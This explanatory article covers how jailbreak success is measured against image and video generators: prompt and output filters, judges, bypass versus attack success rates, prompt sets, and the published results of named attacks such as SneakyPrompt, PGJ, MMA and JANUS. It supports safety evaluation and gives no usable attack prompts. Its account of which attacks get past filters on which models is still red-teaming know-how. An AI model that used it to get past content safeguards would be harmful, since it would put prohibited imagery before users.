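# Measuring jailbreak success against text-to-image and video generators

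## How image and video generators block content, and what counts as a jailbreak

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators are AI systems that turn a written description into a picture or a clip. Anyone can download and run some of them, such as Stable Diffusion. Others, such as the image tool in OpenAI's ChatGPT, are hosted services that users can reach only through the company's own products and programming interface, and that the company can change at any time.

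The companies behind image and video generators usually prohibit certain output, such as sexual or gory pictures, hate symbols and deceptive images of real people, and add safeguards that refuse requests for it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets prohibited content out of a system built to refuse it. Researchers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of prompts that count as successful attacks under their own definition. These definitions differ a good deal, partly because a request can fail at several points between the prompt and the finished output, and some of those failures are easy to mistake for successes.

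### The path of a request

The original prompt is a plain request for a picture that a service prohibits. The target concept is what the picture would show, such as a type of violent act or a named politician in a compromising scene. Services often recognise the original prompt, so an attacker sends a rewritten version, called the attack prompt.

The attack prompt meets a prompt filter first, a check that can stop a request before the system generates anything. The simplest prompt filters look for words on a list. Others are text classifiers, or large language models that read the request and return a verdict. A blocked prompt produces a refusal and no picture. (Some hosted services also reword prompts before passing them on, without telling the user.)

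A prompt that gets through goes to the generator, which may have a built-in safeguard. In concept erasure, developers change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it no longer draws a given concept. The altered model returns a picture with the concept missing or replaced, rather than refusing the prompt. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, a 2025 benchmark for comparing attacks and safeguards, Jin, Weng and colleagues caution that erasure may leave some harmful content behind and can lower image quality.

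The output filter comes last. It inspects the finished picture and can withhold it from the user.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published with the model in April, describes filters of both kinds in a commercial product. Text classifiers refuse some requests outright. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, then checks the text and any uploaded pictures that go into the generator, and afterwards the picture that comes out. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI runs safety models over the prompt, frames of the output, transcripts of the audio and written descriptions of the scene.

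### Why one prompt gives many pictures

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to pictures, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in a series of steps. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, which guide those steps towards a picture that fits the words.

The same prompt gives a different picture each time because the starting noise is random. A number called the seed determines the noise, and Xu, Zhang and Shi point out in *Secret Seeds in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that varying the seed can produce many images from a fixed prompt. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can also hold the seed constant. *Reproducibility*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, explains how to do this so that a test gives the same result again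 within some tolerance. A hosted service may not offer this control.

The same attack prompt can produce a harmful image on one try but not on the next, so a single try is a poor estimate of how often it succeeds. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, generated ten images per prompt and scored each prompt by the share that a classifier labelled unsafe.

### Five conditions for success

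Jin and colleagues give a formal definition of a successful jailbreak. Write p for the original prompt, J(p) for the attack prompt made from it, and x for the image that the generator draws from J(p). The attack succeeds if all of the following hold:

1. The prompt filter lets J(p) through.
2. The generator draws prohibited content, so that x contains it.
3. The output filter lets x through.
4. A judge finds x harmful.
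5. The image x matches p, the original prompt.

The judge in the fourth condition decides whether an output counts as harmful for the purposes of the study. It may be a classifier, a person or a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question and answers in text. The fourth condition is separate from the second, which concerns what is actually in the picture, because the judge can be wrong.

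In this literature, alignment means how far an output shows what the original prompt asked for. The fifth condition compares the picture with the original prompt because an attack prompt may have drifted so far from it that a generator can follow the new wording faithfully and still draw nothing the attacker wanted. Jin and colleagues define alignment as a score between 0 and 1 and require it to equal 1, so anyone applying the definition has to decide how close an output must be to count as a match. They report alignment separately in their results, and the ASR they define for their experiments uses only the other four conditions, requiring harmful content that gets past every safeguard but not a match with the original prompt.

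Other definitions require less. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety research on diffusion models, describes a jailbreak as aiming to generate inappropriate or unsafe content in breach of the model's restrictions, with or without an adversarial attack. Under this definition, the attacker does not have to rewrite anything, and a harmful picture could still count even if it shows the wrong subject.

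### The filter under test and the judge that scores the test

The third and fourth conditions require the output filter to pass a picture as safe and the judge to find the same picture harmful, so an attack succeeds only when the two disagree. If a study uses one classifier with the same threshold in both roles, no picture can meet both conditions, and the success rate is zero for every attack.

How much such a study would miss depends on how many harmful pictures the classifier overlooks. Two rates describe this, and they apply to filters and judges alike. The true positive rate is the share of harmful outputs that a classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. Jin and colleagues tested several image classifiers on 11,439 AI-generated pictures that people had labelled. The rates they published for one of them, Multihead Detector, imply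 these counts:

| Human label | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2,911 | 2,528 | 5,439 |
| Harmless | 251 | 5,749 | 6,000 |
| Total | 3,162 | 8,277 | 11,439 |

The true positive rate is 2,911 / 5,439, or 53.5%, and the false positive rate is 251 / 6,000, or 4.2%.

Suppose a service uses this detector as its output filter and receives all 5,439 harmful pictures. The filter withholds 2,911 and shows the user 2,528. A study that also used the detector as its judge would count all 2,528 as harmless and report that no attack had worked. GPT-4o, a vision-language model with a true positive rate of 86.4% on the same pictures, would recognise about 2,185 of them as harmful if its mistakes were independent of the detector's. The real figure is probably lower, because a picture that is hard for one model is often hard for another. The judge therefore ought to be a separate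 model that tends to make different mistakes from the filter.

Counting every picture that passes the filter as a successful jailbreak causes the reverse error. The detector let through 8,277 of the pictures in the table, and 5,749 of those were harmless.

In their main experiments, Jin and colleagues mostly kept filtering and judging separate. GPT-4o-mini filtered the prompts, Multihead Detector filtered the images, and GPT-4o acted as judge. GPT-4o also decided whether each image matched the original prompt, so a single misreading could distort both results. The researchers also had people check whether the images were harmful, which yields a human-verified ASR. For its Images 2.0 test, OpenAI used a separate grader and took the consensus of ten judgements per image. The company does not name the grader model, and outsiders cannot tell how closely it resembles the filter it was grading.

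Studies often report a third statistic, kappa, when they compare a judge with human raters or human raters with one another. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, the detector and the human labels agree on 2,911 + 5,749 pictures, or 75.7% of the total. The detector flags 27.6% of pictures, and people label 47.5% harmful. Two raters choosing at random at those rates would both choose "harmful" 13.1% of the time and "harmless" 38.0% of the time, so chance agreement is 51.1%. Kappa is therefore (0.757 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511), or about 0.50, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

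Kappa also depends on the share of images that are harmful. If only 5% were harmful and the detector kept the same true and false positive rates, raw agreement would rise to 94% while kappa fell to about 0.43. High raw agreement on a mostly harmless set is therefore weak evidence that a judge can find the harmful images.

### Testing a model and testing a service

Researchers can test the generator alone, with every filter off, or send prompts through the complete service as a user would. The results can be far apart, as OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 illustrate. The company generated 3,112 images from prompts that it had designed to provoke violations, and the grader judged 685 of them, or 22.0%, to break its policy. The image filter caught 598 of the 685, a true positive rate of 87.3%. The prompt filter caught 529, most of which the image filter had caught too, and the two together caught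 658. That left 27 violating images, 0.9% of the 3,112, that the filters would have let a user see. (OpenAI gives no count of harmless images that the filters flagged, so nobody can work out their false positive rate from the card.)

Both 22.0% and 0.9% are fair results, but they measure different things. Quoting 22.0% as the service's failure rate would overstate it by a factor of about 25. For a downloadable model, a figure like 22.0% may be more relevant, because whoever runs the model can switch off its external filters.

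In the card's results for "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons before it generates an image, the filters caught 87.5% of violating images, compared with 96.1% in standard mode. Violating images still got past the filters in about the same share of cases, 58 of 6,944 (0.8%), because the generator produced fewer of them. OpenAI attributes this to training that teaches the model to turn a harmful request into a safe image. Comparing the filters alone would therefore make thinking mode look less safe than standard mode.

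In a bare-model test, a generator can look safe because it draws badly. Leng and colleagues disabled all external safeguards on seven open models: two diffusion models and five multimodal large language models, which handle language and image generation in one system. The diffusion models scored as safer. However, when the researchers examined the images generated from 50 crude prompts from the forum 4chan, 80.0% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were damaged, with garbled shapes, black patches or stray lettering. When they replaced the offensive words with harmless ones, 75.5% were still damaged, so the offensive words were not the main cause. Across all seven models, the classifier that served as judge labelled 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe. Both diffusion models also scored zero on a set of unsafe prompts in Chinese, which they could not interpret. A better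 model with the same safeguards, or none, would have scored as more dangerous on these tests.

### Who relies on the rate

Researchers who propose a new attack use its attack success rate (ASR) to argue that it beats earlier ones, and the outcome of that comparison can depend on which rate they choose. Two of the attacks that Jin and colleagues tested got past the filters about half the time but had an ASR below 10%.

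Developers use the rate of unsafe images presented to users to compare versions of a product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* sorts the results of its test prompts into safe images, blocked attempts and unsafe images presented to the user. Sunburst, one of the two models in that release, presented an unsafe image for 1.09% of the prompts, against 1.64% for Images 2.0, but OpenAI found that the difference was not statistically significant. The total also depends on the mix of prompts, since Sunburst's rate was zero for extremism and 2.86% for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. The 1.64% reported for Images 2.0 is nearly twice the 0.9% implied by that model's earlier card. The later card does not explain the gap, but it limits its findings to a fixed set of prompts and the particular safeguards tested. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for a later version, Images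 2.6.

A regulator is likely to care most about how many harmful pictures reach the public. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts its users' output at 4 billion images a week, so one harmful picture in a million would come to 4,000 a week. The 1.09% rate on OpenAI's test prompts can't be applied to that total, because OpenAI wrote those prompts to provoke violations and warns that they do not represent ordinary traffic. A success rate on such prompts measures how well the safeguards hold against someone trying to get past them. Estimating what the public sees would require a sample of ordinary requests.

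## Choosing what to count: a bypassed filter, a harmful image or the image requested

An attack's success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Researchers choose how far an attack has to get to count as a success and which attempts to include, and both choices can change the rate a good deal.

### The measures and their denominators

Papers on image generators mostly use the measures below, though not always under these names.

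| Measure | What counts | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate | Attack prompts that no filter blocks, whatever the image shows | All attack prompts |
| Text-filter success (TASR) | Attack prompts that pass the prompt filter | All attack prompts |
| Image-filter success (IASR-N) | Attack prompts with at least one image in N that passes the output filter and that the judge calls harmful | Attack prompts that passed the prompt filter |
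| ASR | Attack prompts that pass every filter and give an image that the judge calls harmful | All attack prompts |
| ASR-N | The same, for at least one image in N | All attack prompts |
| Human-verified ASR | Successes under the ASR that people also call harmful | All attack prompts |

Image-filter success has a smaller denominator than the others because it leaves out every prompt that the text filter stopped. In *JANUS*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) report it for their own attack and several earlier ones. With eight images per prompt on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, JANUS had an image-filter success rate of 46.65%, and an earlier attack, PGJ, had 41.21%. But 94.25% of the JANUS prompts had passed the text filter, compared with 32.75% of the PGJ prompts, so out of 1,000 prompts from each attack, JANUS would succeed with about 440 and PGJ with about 135.

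The smaller denominator can also be zero. No prompt from another attack, MMP, passed the text filter on that model, so its image-filter success rate is 0/0, which is undefined. Zheng and colleagues list it as 0.00%. If some prompts had passed, the image filter might have stopped all of the resulting images or none of them.

Zheng and colleagues define ASR-N as text-filter success multiplied by image-filter success, but several of their published figures do not equal that product. For the QFA attack, the product is 10.6% (37.00% × 28.65%), but the paper lists an ASR-8 of 25.30%. For PGJ, the product is 13.5% and the listed figure is 17.15%. For JANUS, the new attack, the two nearly agree, at 44.0% and 43.15%. Applying the definition strictly would widen JANUS's lead, because the best earlier result would fall from 25.30% to 13.5%. It would also put PGJ ahead of QFA, so the published ASR-8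 figures are an unreliable basis for ranking the older attacks.

Papers also use the same name for different measures. *SneakyPrompt* (2023), whose attack later papers often use for comparison, counts a prompt toward its "bypass rate" only if the prompt passes the filter and the image keeps the prohibited content. It divides that count by the total number of queries. The result is close to what most other papers call an attack success rate (ASR).

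Definitions of ASR differ mainly in whether the image has to match the request. *PC^2* (2026), a study of politically sensitive pictures of public figures, requires the system to produce an image that keeps the sensitive meaning and shows the intended person recognisably. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), which studies text drawn inside images, requires the text to be harmful and relevant to the original request. A harmful picture of the wrong subject fails under both definitions, but it could count as a success under the ASR that Jin and colleagues use.

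*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) divides the number of violating responses by the number of responses evaluated. Researchers who use this measure have to state whether they count requests that timed out or returned a damaged file. Suppose that a tester sends 100 prompts, 20 of them time out and 16 give a violating image. The ASR is 16% if the timeouts are counted in the denominator and 20% if they are not. Refusals, unlike timeouts, result from the safeguards, so they belong in the denominator.

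### Models that never block a prompt

The bypass rate is meaningful only for systems that have a filter. A model that has undergone concept erasure and has no filters around it produces an output for every prompt, so its bypass rate is 1 for every attack and for the original prompts without an attack.

Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, when they tested an attack called PromptTune. They reported bypass rates for three filters, but an average CLIP score for MACE and SafeGen, two methods that alter a model's weights to suppress sexual content. CLIP is a model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers, and the score measures how similar an image's numbers are to those of the original prompt.

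The average score can show whether an attack brings the images closer to the request. On one set of prompts, images from a MACE-protected model averaged 0.231 for the original prompts and 0.222 for the simplest version of PromptTune, so the rewriting made the match slightly worse. But the average does not show how many images contained nudity. A few explicit images among many harmless ones could have the same average as a set of images that all resembled the request a little.

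Jiang and colleagues did use a cut-off when assembling training data for their attack. They counted a prompt as successful only if its image passed the filter and scored above 0.26 for resemblance to the prompt. They could have reported the share of test images above that cut-off as a rate, though it would have measured resemblance rather than harm.

An ASR can measure attacks on both filters and altered models, because a judge examines the images in either case. Without filters, every prompt automatically meets the filter conditions, so the ASR is the share of prompts whose image the judge classifies as harmful. A study that tests both kinds of safeguard can then compare them on one scale if it uses the same prompts and a judge that works equally well on both sets of images.

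### Five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Jin and colleagues tested DACA, PGJ, SneakyPrompt and two further attacks, MMA and Ring-A-Bell, on seven generators. They used 400 original prompts that covered violence, hate, sexual content and other prohibited subjects. One prompt in 400 is 0.25%, so their percentages convert exactly into counts. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Attack | Passed both filters | Judge called harmful | People agreed |
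|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 228 (57.00%) | 33 (8.25%) | 32 (8.00%) |
| PGJ | 207 (51.75%) | 23 (5.75%) | 22 (5.50%) |
| SneakyPrompt | 28 (7.00%) | 28 (7.00%) | 27 (6.75%) |
| MMA | 19 (4.75%) | 19 (4.75%) | 19 (4.75%) |
| Ring-A-Bell | 2 (0.50%) | 2 (0.50%) | 0 (0%) |

By bypass rate, PGJ beats SneakyPrompt by a factor of about seven, with 207 prompts to 28. By ASR it trails, with 23 to 28, and it still trails after the human check, with 22 to 27. A researcher could therefore truthfully report either method as the better one, depending on the metric chosen.

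Only 11% of the PGJ prompts and 14% of the DACA prompts that passed the filters produced an image that the judge classified as harmful. Both attacks use a language model to reword the request. If the new wording loses the harmful content, the prompt and output filters have nothing to block, so a failed rewrite can raise the bypass rate. An attack that made every request harmless would have a bypass rate near 100% and an ASR near zero.

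The gap of five successes between SneakyPrompt and PGJ could easily be chance, but SneakyPrompt had the higher ASR on all seven generators, with 216 successes to PGJ's 111 out of 2,800 prompts each. The seven comparisons are not independent, since they used the same original prompts. DACA's first place is less secure, because it led SneakyPrompt only on Stable Diffusion 1.5, tied with it on one other generator and trailed on the other five.

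### Problems in the published results

For SneakyPrompt, MMA and Ring-A-Bell, the bypass rate equals the attack success rate (ASR) on every generator. These attacks got 367 prompts past the filters across the seven models, and GPT-4o, the judge, labeled the output harmful in all 367 cases. For PGJ and DACA together, it labeled the output harmful in 290 of 2,985 cases.

Chance is an unlikely explanation if the judge gave one verdict per prompt. Even if all 49 outputs from these three attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were harmful, a judge with GPT-4o's true positive rate of 86.4% would flag all 49 less than once in a thousand runs.

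Neither the paper nor its supplement gives a reason. The supplement has a separate formula for each rate, and only the ASR formula multiplies by the judge's verdict. The researchers may have recorded a bypass for these attacks only when the image was also harmful, much as *SneakyPrompt* does, in which case the true bypass rates would be higher than the published ones. Or they may have treated every output that passed the filters as harmful, in which case the ASR might be too high.

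The human check limits how wrong the ASR can be. People confirmed 209 of SneakyPrompt's 216 successes and 128 of MMA's 133, but only 7 of Ring-A-Bell's 18. So SneakyPrompt's ASR is probably about right, but its bypass rate is doubtful. The reversal between PGJ and SneakyPrompt depends on that bypass rate, and would disappear if more than 207 of SneakyPrompt's prompts had in fact bypassed the filter. PGJ's fall from 207 to 23 does not depend on it.

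Jin and colleagues define the alignment score as the number of matching images divided by all attack prompts, but MMA's published scores don't seem to fit that definition. Its score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 58.42%, although only 19 of its 400 prompts (4.75%) got an image past the filters. The denominator can't be 400, since 58.42% of 400 is not a whole number. But 111 out of 190 is 58.42%, which suggests that the researchers generated ten images for each of the 19 prompts that got through and divided by that total. MMA's figures for the other six generators fit the same pattern.

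If there were ten images per prompt, the formulas do not show how ten verdicts became one success or failure, because they refer to only one image. Counting a prompt as successful when any of its ten images looked harmful would make the judge's perfect record less surprising, but it would also produce many false alarms. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless pictures in the benchmark's earlier test. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one image for about a quarter of prompts with ten harmless images. DACA's recorded successes were only 14% of the prompts that passed, so this explanation does not fit well either.

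The ASR leaves out the fifth condition, a match with the original prompt, and the published alignment scores are not enough to add it. For MMA, the judge called the output harmful for every prompt that got through, so roughly 11 prompts (58.42% of 19) meet all five conditions. For SneakyPrompt, the estimate is about 8 (30.09% of 28). For DACA, 30.00% of the images matched, but most of the prompts that passed did not produce a harmful image, so the matching images might include all 33 harmful ones or none of them. DACA could therefore rank first or last under the full definition. Determining its rank would require a record of whether each image was harmful and whether it matched the original prompt.

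The human-verified ASR does not exceed the ASR in any row because, according to the supplement, an image counts as a human-verified success only if it passes both filters, GPT-4o classifies it as harmful and the human annotators agree. Even if the annotators also reviewed images that GPT-4o had classified as harmless, their judgments of those images could not add a success.

When people check only the images the judge flagged, they remove its false alarms but not its misses. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 195 of DACA's prompts passed the filters but produced images that GPT-4o did not judge harmful. If GPT-4o again caught 86.4% of harmful images, it would have missed about five successes beyond the 32 that people confirmed. The human-verified ASR is therefore better read as a lower bound. In *PC^2*, annotators decide whether each output meets the criteria, and no automatic judge excludes images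 first, so the two approaches can give different rates for the same images.

### What makes two rates comparable

Two attack success rates (ASRs) may not be comparable even if they share a name and a formula. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) points out that an ASR changes meaning when the dataset, model, judge or test protocol changes. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out when a comparison is valid. Their examples are jailbreaks of language models, but the reasoning also applies to images.

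Suppose one attack has an ASR of 65% and another has 40%. Nobody disputes that the first number is larger. The claim that the first attack is better goes further, because it concerns requests that the researchers did not test. It treats each ASR as an estimate of some underlying quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. Here, the estimand is the probability that the attack succeeds across all the requests of interest, under stated conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of two rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions:

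1. **Conceptual coherence.** The estimands are quantities that it makes sense to compare, and a difference between them would support the claim.
2. **Measurement validity.** Each rate accurately measures its own estimand.

They illustrate conceptual coherence with a medical trial. If researchers compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, no doctor would accept the result as evidence that the new treatment was better. Adding patients would not help, because the two rates would be more precise but would still measure different things. A significance test comparing one attack's bypass rate with another's ASR has the same problem.

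Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define the quantity they want to estimate by specifying what counts as success, which population of harmful requests they are studying, and what resources and information the attacker has. Researchers also need a rule for combining several attempts at the same request. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise one published comparison that used 392 responses per request for one attack and a single response for the other.

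The success rate also depends on the denominator. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the term "attack success rate" is misleading, because it usually describes the share of an attacker's goals that are achieved, not the share of individual attacks that succeed. Suppose a researcher writes five attack prompts for each of 100 original prompts, and 50 of the 500 work, spread over 40 of the originals. The rate is 10% of attack prompts but 40% of goals. Either measure could be reasonable, but it would not be reasonable to compare one paper's rate per attack prompt with another's rate per goal.

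Measurement validity can fail even when both studies have the same estimand. The test prompts may not ask for prohibited content, or the judge may make more mistakes on one system's output than on another's. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems, so one has an expected ASR of 60% and the other 46%. A single accuracy figure for the judge would not reveal this problem, so they recommend reporting its performance separately for each system and attack.

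Both conditions matter when one compares Jin and colleagues with Zheng and colleagues. Each group tested SneakyPrompt, MMA and PGJ on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo:

| Attack | Jin and colleagues, ASR | Zheng and colleagues, ASR-1 | Zheng and colleagues, ASR-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 8.00% | 5.36% | 11.24% |
| MMA | 5.25% | 1.30% | 4.00% |
| PGJ | 4.25% | 5.40% | 17.15% |

PGJ comes last in one study and first in the other. The attacks and the generator have the same names in both, but almost everything else differs. Jin and colleagues used 400 prompts from many categories of harm and had GPT-4o judge the images. Zheng and colleagues used 200 sexual or otherwise explicit prompts from Civitai, a site for sharing image models and their output. They also used different filters and had a small image classifier judge the images. Both studies could be right about their own set-ups,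 but their figures do not show which attack is stronger in general, and averaging them would not estimate any clearly defined quantity.

A fair comparison also needs a baseline, the result for the original prompts with no attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* pairs each ASR with the rate of violating responses to unmodified prompts, because a system may produce some violating responses without an attack. When Jiang and colleagues tested their Civitai prompts against an image filter, 53% of the original prompts got past it, compared with 30% under Ring-A-Bell, so the attack lowered the success rate on this measure.

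A rate can meet both conditions and still leave out how severe the images are. Bypass rates and ASRs count each image as a success or a failure, so a mildly suggestive picture weighs as much as an extremely violent one. Two attacks can therefore have the same ASR even if one produces far worse images. *PRJ* (2025) calls the two rates coarse for this reason and proposes supplementing them with measures of severity, including the average toxicity of the images and how much it varies. However, severity scores add another judgement that can be wrong, and a mean severity score, like a mean CLIP score, does not show how many images exceeded the threshold.

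None of this applies to testers who only want to find out whether a safeguard can fail, because one harmful image is enough to show that it can. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much adversarial testing has this aim. Their conditions apply when someone turns the findings into rates and compares them.

### When the bypass rate is the right measure

If a test targets only a filter, the bypass rate measures the filter's performance directly. A prompt filter reads only text, and whether a prompt that gets past it produces a harmful image depends on the generator. Including image harm in the score would penalise or reward the filter for the generator's behaviour.

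Jin and colleagues ran such a test before their attack experiments. They gave several prompt filters a set of attack prompts made with MMA and recorded the share that each filter caught. The bypass rate is the remainder:

| Prompt filter | Attack prompts let through | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 86.8% | 1.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 29.3% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.5% | 13.8% |
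| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 54.8% |

The right-hand column, based on 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, is needed because a filter that blocked everything would have a perfect bypass rate of zero. GPT-4o has the lowest bypass rate of the four, but it would refuse more than half of harmless requests. GPT-4o-mini lets through slightly more attack prompts but blocks about a quarter as many harmless ones, so most services would probably prefer it.

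For an output filter tested on images that people have labelled harmful, the bypass rate is simply 1 minus the true positive rate.

For a prompt filter, the test also assumes that every attack prompt is still a request for prohibited content. On a second set, which contained edited MMA prompts, GPT-4o's bypass rate rose from 0.9% to 12.5%. The filter may have missed more of the harmful requests, or the editing may have removed what made some of them harmful, in which case letting them through was correct. The text scores alone don't show which explanation is right, but a researcher could run the prompts that passed the filter through a generator with its other safeguards off and have a judge look at the images.

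## Choosing the test prompts and the number of attempts

All of these rates are valid only if the original prompts ask for something prohibited. Most researchers take their prompts from public sets rather than write hundreds themselves. Some of these sets contain many harmless requests, and others contain only prompts that have already worked. Researchers also choose how many images to generate for each prompt, and changing that number alone can double the success rate.

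### The common prompt sets

I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) contains 4,703 prompts in seven categories of harm, taken from Lexica, a website that collects real users' prompts. *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, criticises I2P and similar sets for taking their labels from automatic text moderation, with no human check.

NSFW-200 is much smaller, with 200 prompts that the SneakyPrompt researchers had GPT-4 write. ("NSFW" stands for "not safe for work", the usual label for sexual or gory material.) Zhang and colleagues describe the prompts as pornographic and violent, but when Jin and colleagues had people sort them, all 200 went into the sexual category. Results on NSFW-200 are therefore weak evidence about violent images.

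The MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell prompt sets are named after attacks and contain attack prompts rather than plain requests. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, trace the MMA set to LAION-COCO, a collection of image captions, and describe its content as sexual. Jin and colleagues used 2,000 MMA prompts, some in their original form and some with the non-dictionary words removed. According to *InGuard* (2026), an Alibaba paper on safeguards for image generators, the Ring-A-Bell prompts were optimised against earlier versions of Stable Diffusion. Using either set tests whether a fixed list of old attack prompts still works.

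Zhang and colleagues built T2I-RiskyPrompt partly to improve on the labels in earlier prompt sets. They gathered 12,251 prompts from those sets, the web and GPT-4o, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a clearer style, and removed near-duplicates. GPT-4o proposed categories for each prompt, and people checked them. A further filter on the images left 6,432 prompts in 14 subcategories, from explicit pornography to company logos. Each prompt comes with a written explanation of what makes its image risky, so an automatic judge can look for that content.

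The rewriting made the harmful requests more explicit, which probably made them easier for a filter to catch. Without a filter, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a risky image for 79.0% of the prompts on average across the subcategories, and a keyword filter cut that to 11.9%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks are generally easier to spot in prompts than in images. But they wrote the keyword list themselves, after finding that existing lists missed many of the risks in the set, so the same filter might do worse on prompts written by users.

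### Prompts that ask for nothing harmful

Jin and colleagues had people relabel all 4,703 prompts in I2P. The annotators labeled 1,708 (36.3%) as safe or irrelevant to image safety and another 1,651 (35.1%) as copyright, a category that the original labels did not include. The share labeled sexual fell from 17.7% to 2.6% (122 prompts), and the share labeled harassment fell from 13.3% to 0.1% (six prompts). Without the safe and copyright prompts, 1,344 remain, less than a third of the set.

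The annotators also classed 371 of 500 prompts from 4chan and 59 of 200 from Civitai as safe or irrelevant. Zheng and colleagues took the prompts for their JANUS tests from Civitai.

A prompt that reads as harmless can still produce a harmful picture, so 36.3% is only a rough estimate of the share that cannot succeed. The effect on a success rate depends on what the study counts. Take 1,000 prompts, 363 of them harmless, and a filter that stops 80% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones:

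- The filter lets through 127 harmful prompts and all 363 harmless ones. The bypass rate is 49.0%, although only 20% of the harmful requests got past.
- If each of those 127 prompts gives a harmful image and the harmless prompts give none, the ASR is 12.7%, although 20% of the harmful requests succeeded.

The harmless prompts more than double one measure and cut the other by over a third. They also make attacks harder to tell apart. If two attacks succeed on 50% and 30% of harmful prompts, their ASRs on this set would be about 32% and 19%, a gap of 13 points instead of 20.

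Harmless prompts can also raise the ASR if the judge only checks whether the system followed the prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Junjie Chu and colleagues had written for text models. Even without an attack, 80% to 94% of the prompts in some categories counted as successes. One prompt in the adult-content category was a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work, which no provider's policy would plausibly forbid. Of the ten prompts on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were harmless. An image study would have the same problem if it counted every picture that matched its prompt as a success.

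The copyright prompts can raise or lower the success rate, depending on the judge. A judge trained on nudity and gore will mark a perfect copy of a cartoon character as safe, while one that follows a company's full policy may flag it. Jin and colleagues left copyright out of their 400-prompt attack test because human annotators would have struggled to check the judge's verdicts.

The practical remedy is to have people check every prompt against the written policy before the test, and to publish how many they removed and why. Researchers who have already used I2P can recompute their rates on the relabelled prompts if they kept the result for each prompt.

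### Prompts kept because they work

Some test sets include only prompts that have already produced harmful images. Six-CD includes a prompt only if at least four of five generations were unsafe, according to *InGuard*. Zhang and colleagues ran their candidate prompts through two generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and dropped those whose images lacked the intended content.

If a generator never draws the target concept from a prompt, even with its safeguards off, that prompt cannot show whether the safeguards work, so there is good reason to exclude it. But a 90% success rate on the filtered set covers only requests that a particular model was already known to fulfil, and it can be far above the rate for harmful requests in general.

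Some prompts also pass selection by chance, which inflates the success rate if it includes the images used for selection. Suppose that 1,000 prompts each have a 50% chance of giving an unsafe image, and that a prompt passes if at least four of its five test images are unsafe. About 188 prompts will pass, and 83% of their test images will be unsafe. If researchers then generate new images from the same 188 prompts, only about 50% will be unsafe. Researchers should therefore calculate the success rate from new images only.

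Filtering a prompt set on one model may also make that model look less safe than its rivals. On T2I-RiskyPrompt, Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest average share of risky prompts among eight generators, at 92.3%, and FLUX came third at 88.9%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the newer models' high scores to their better instruction-following. That may well be right, since HiDream, which was not used in the filtering, came second at 90.3%. But the filtering favoured higher scores for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, because prompts that failed to produce risky images on those two models were liable to be dropped.

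### Old attack prompts on new models

Attack prompts tuned to one model may lose their effect on another. *InGuard* provides a useful test, because its researchers ran six prompt sets on the same five recent open models. They drew one image per prompt and had a vision-language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, decide which images were risky. The sixth set, RevGen, is their own. To make it, they had a vision-language model describe real images from the internet and used the descriptions as prompts. These are the shares of pornographic prompts that gave a risky image:

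| Model | RevGen | Ring-A-Bell | Six-CD | T2ISafety | I2P | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 76.92% | 60.34% | 55.32% | 19.15% | 12.77% | 25.53% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 64.08% | 50.00% | 46.28% | 15.96% | 16.49% | 11.17% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 51.71% | 44.83% | 26.06% | 12.77% | 4.26% | 2.66% |
| InternVL-U | 47.08% | 44.83% | 17.02% | 8.86% | 4.26% | 4.73% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 30.50% | 52.78% | 11.17% | 2.96% | 3.21% | 1.24% |

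MMA prompts produced a risky image from the FLUX.2 model about once in 80 tries, while RevGen's plain descriptions produced one almost a third of the time. The low MMA rate is mostly because prompts tuned to older models transfer badly to this one, so a developer who tested only with MMA prompts might wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

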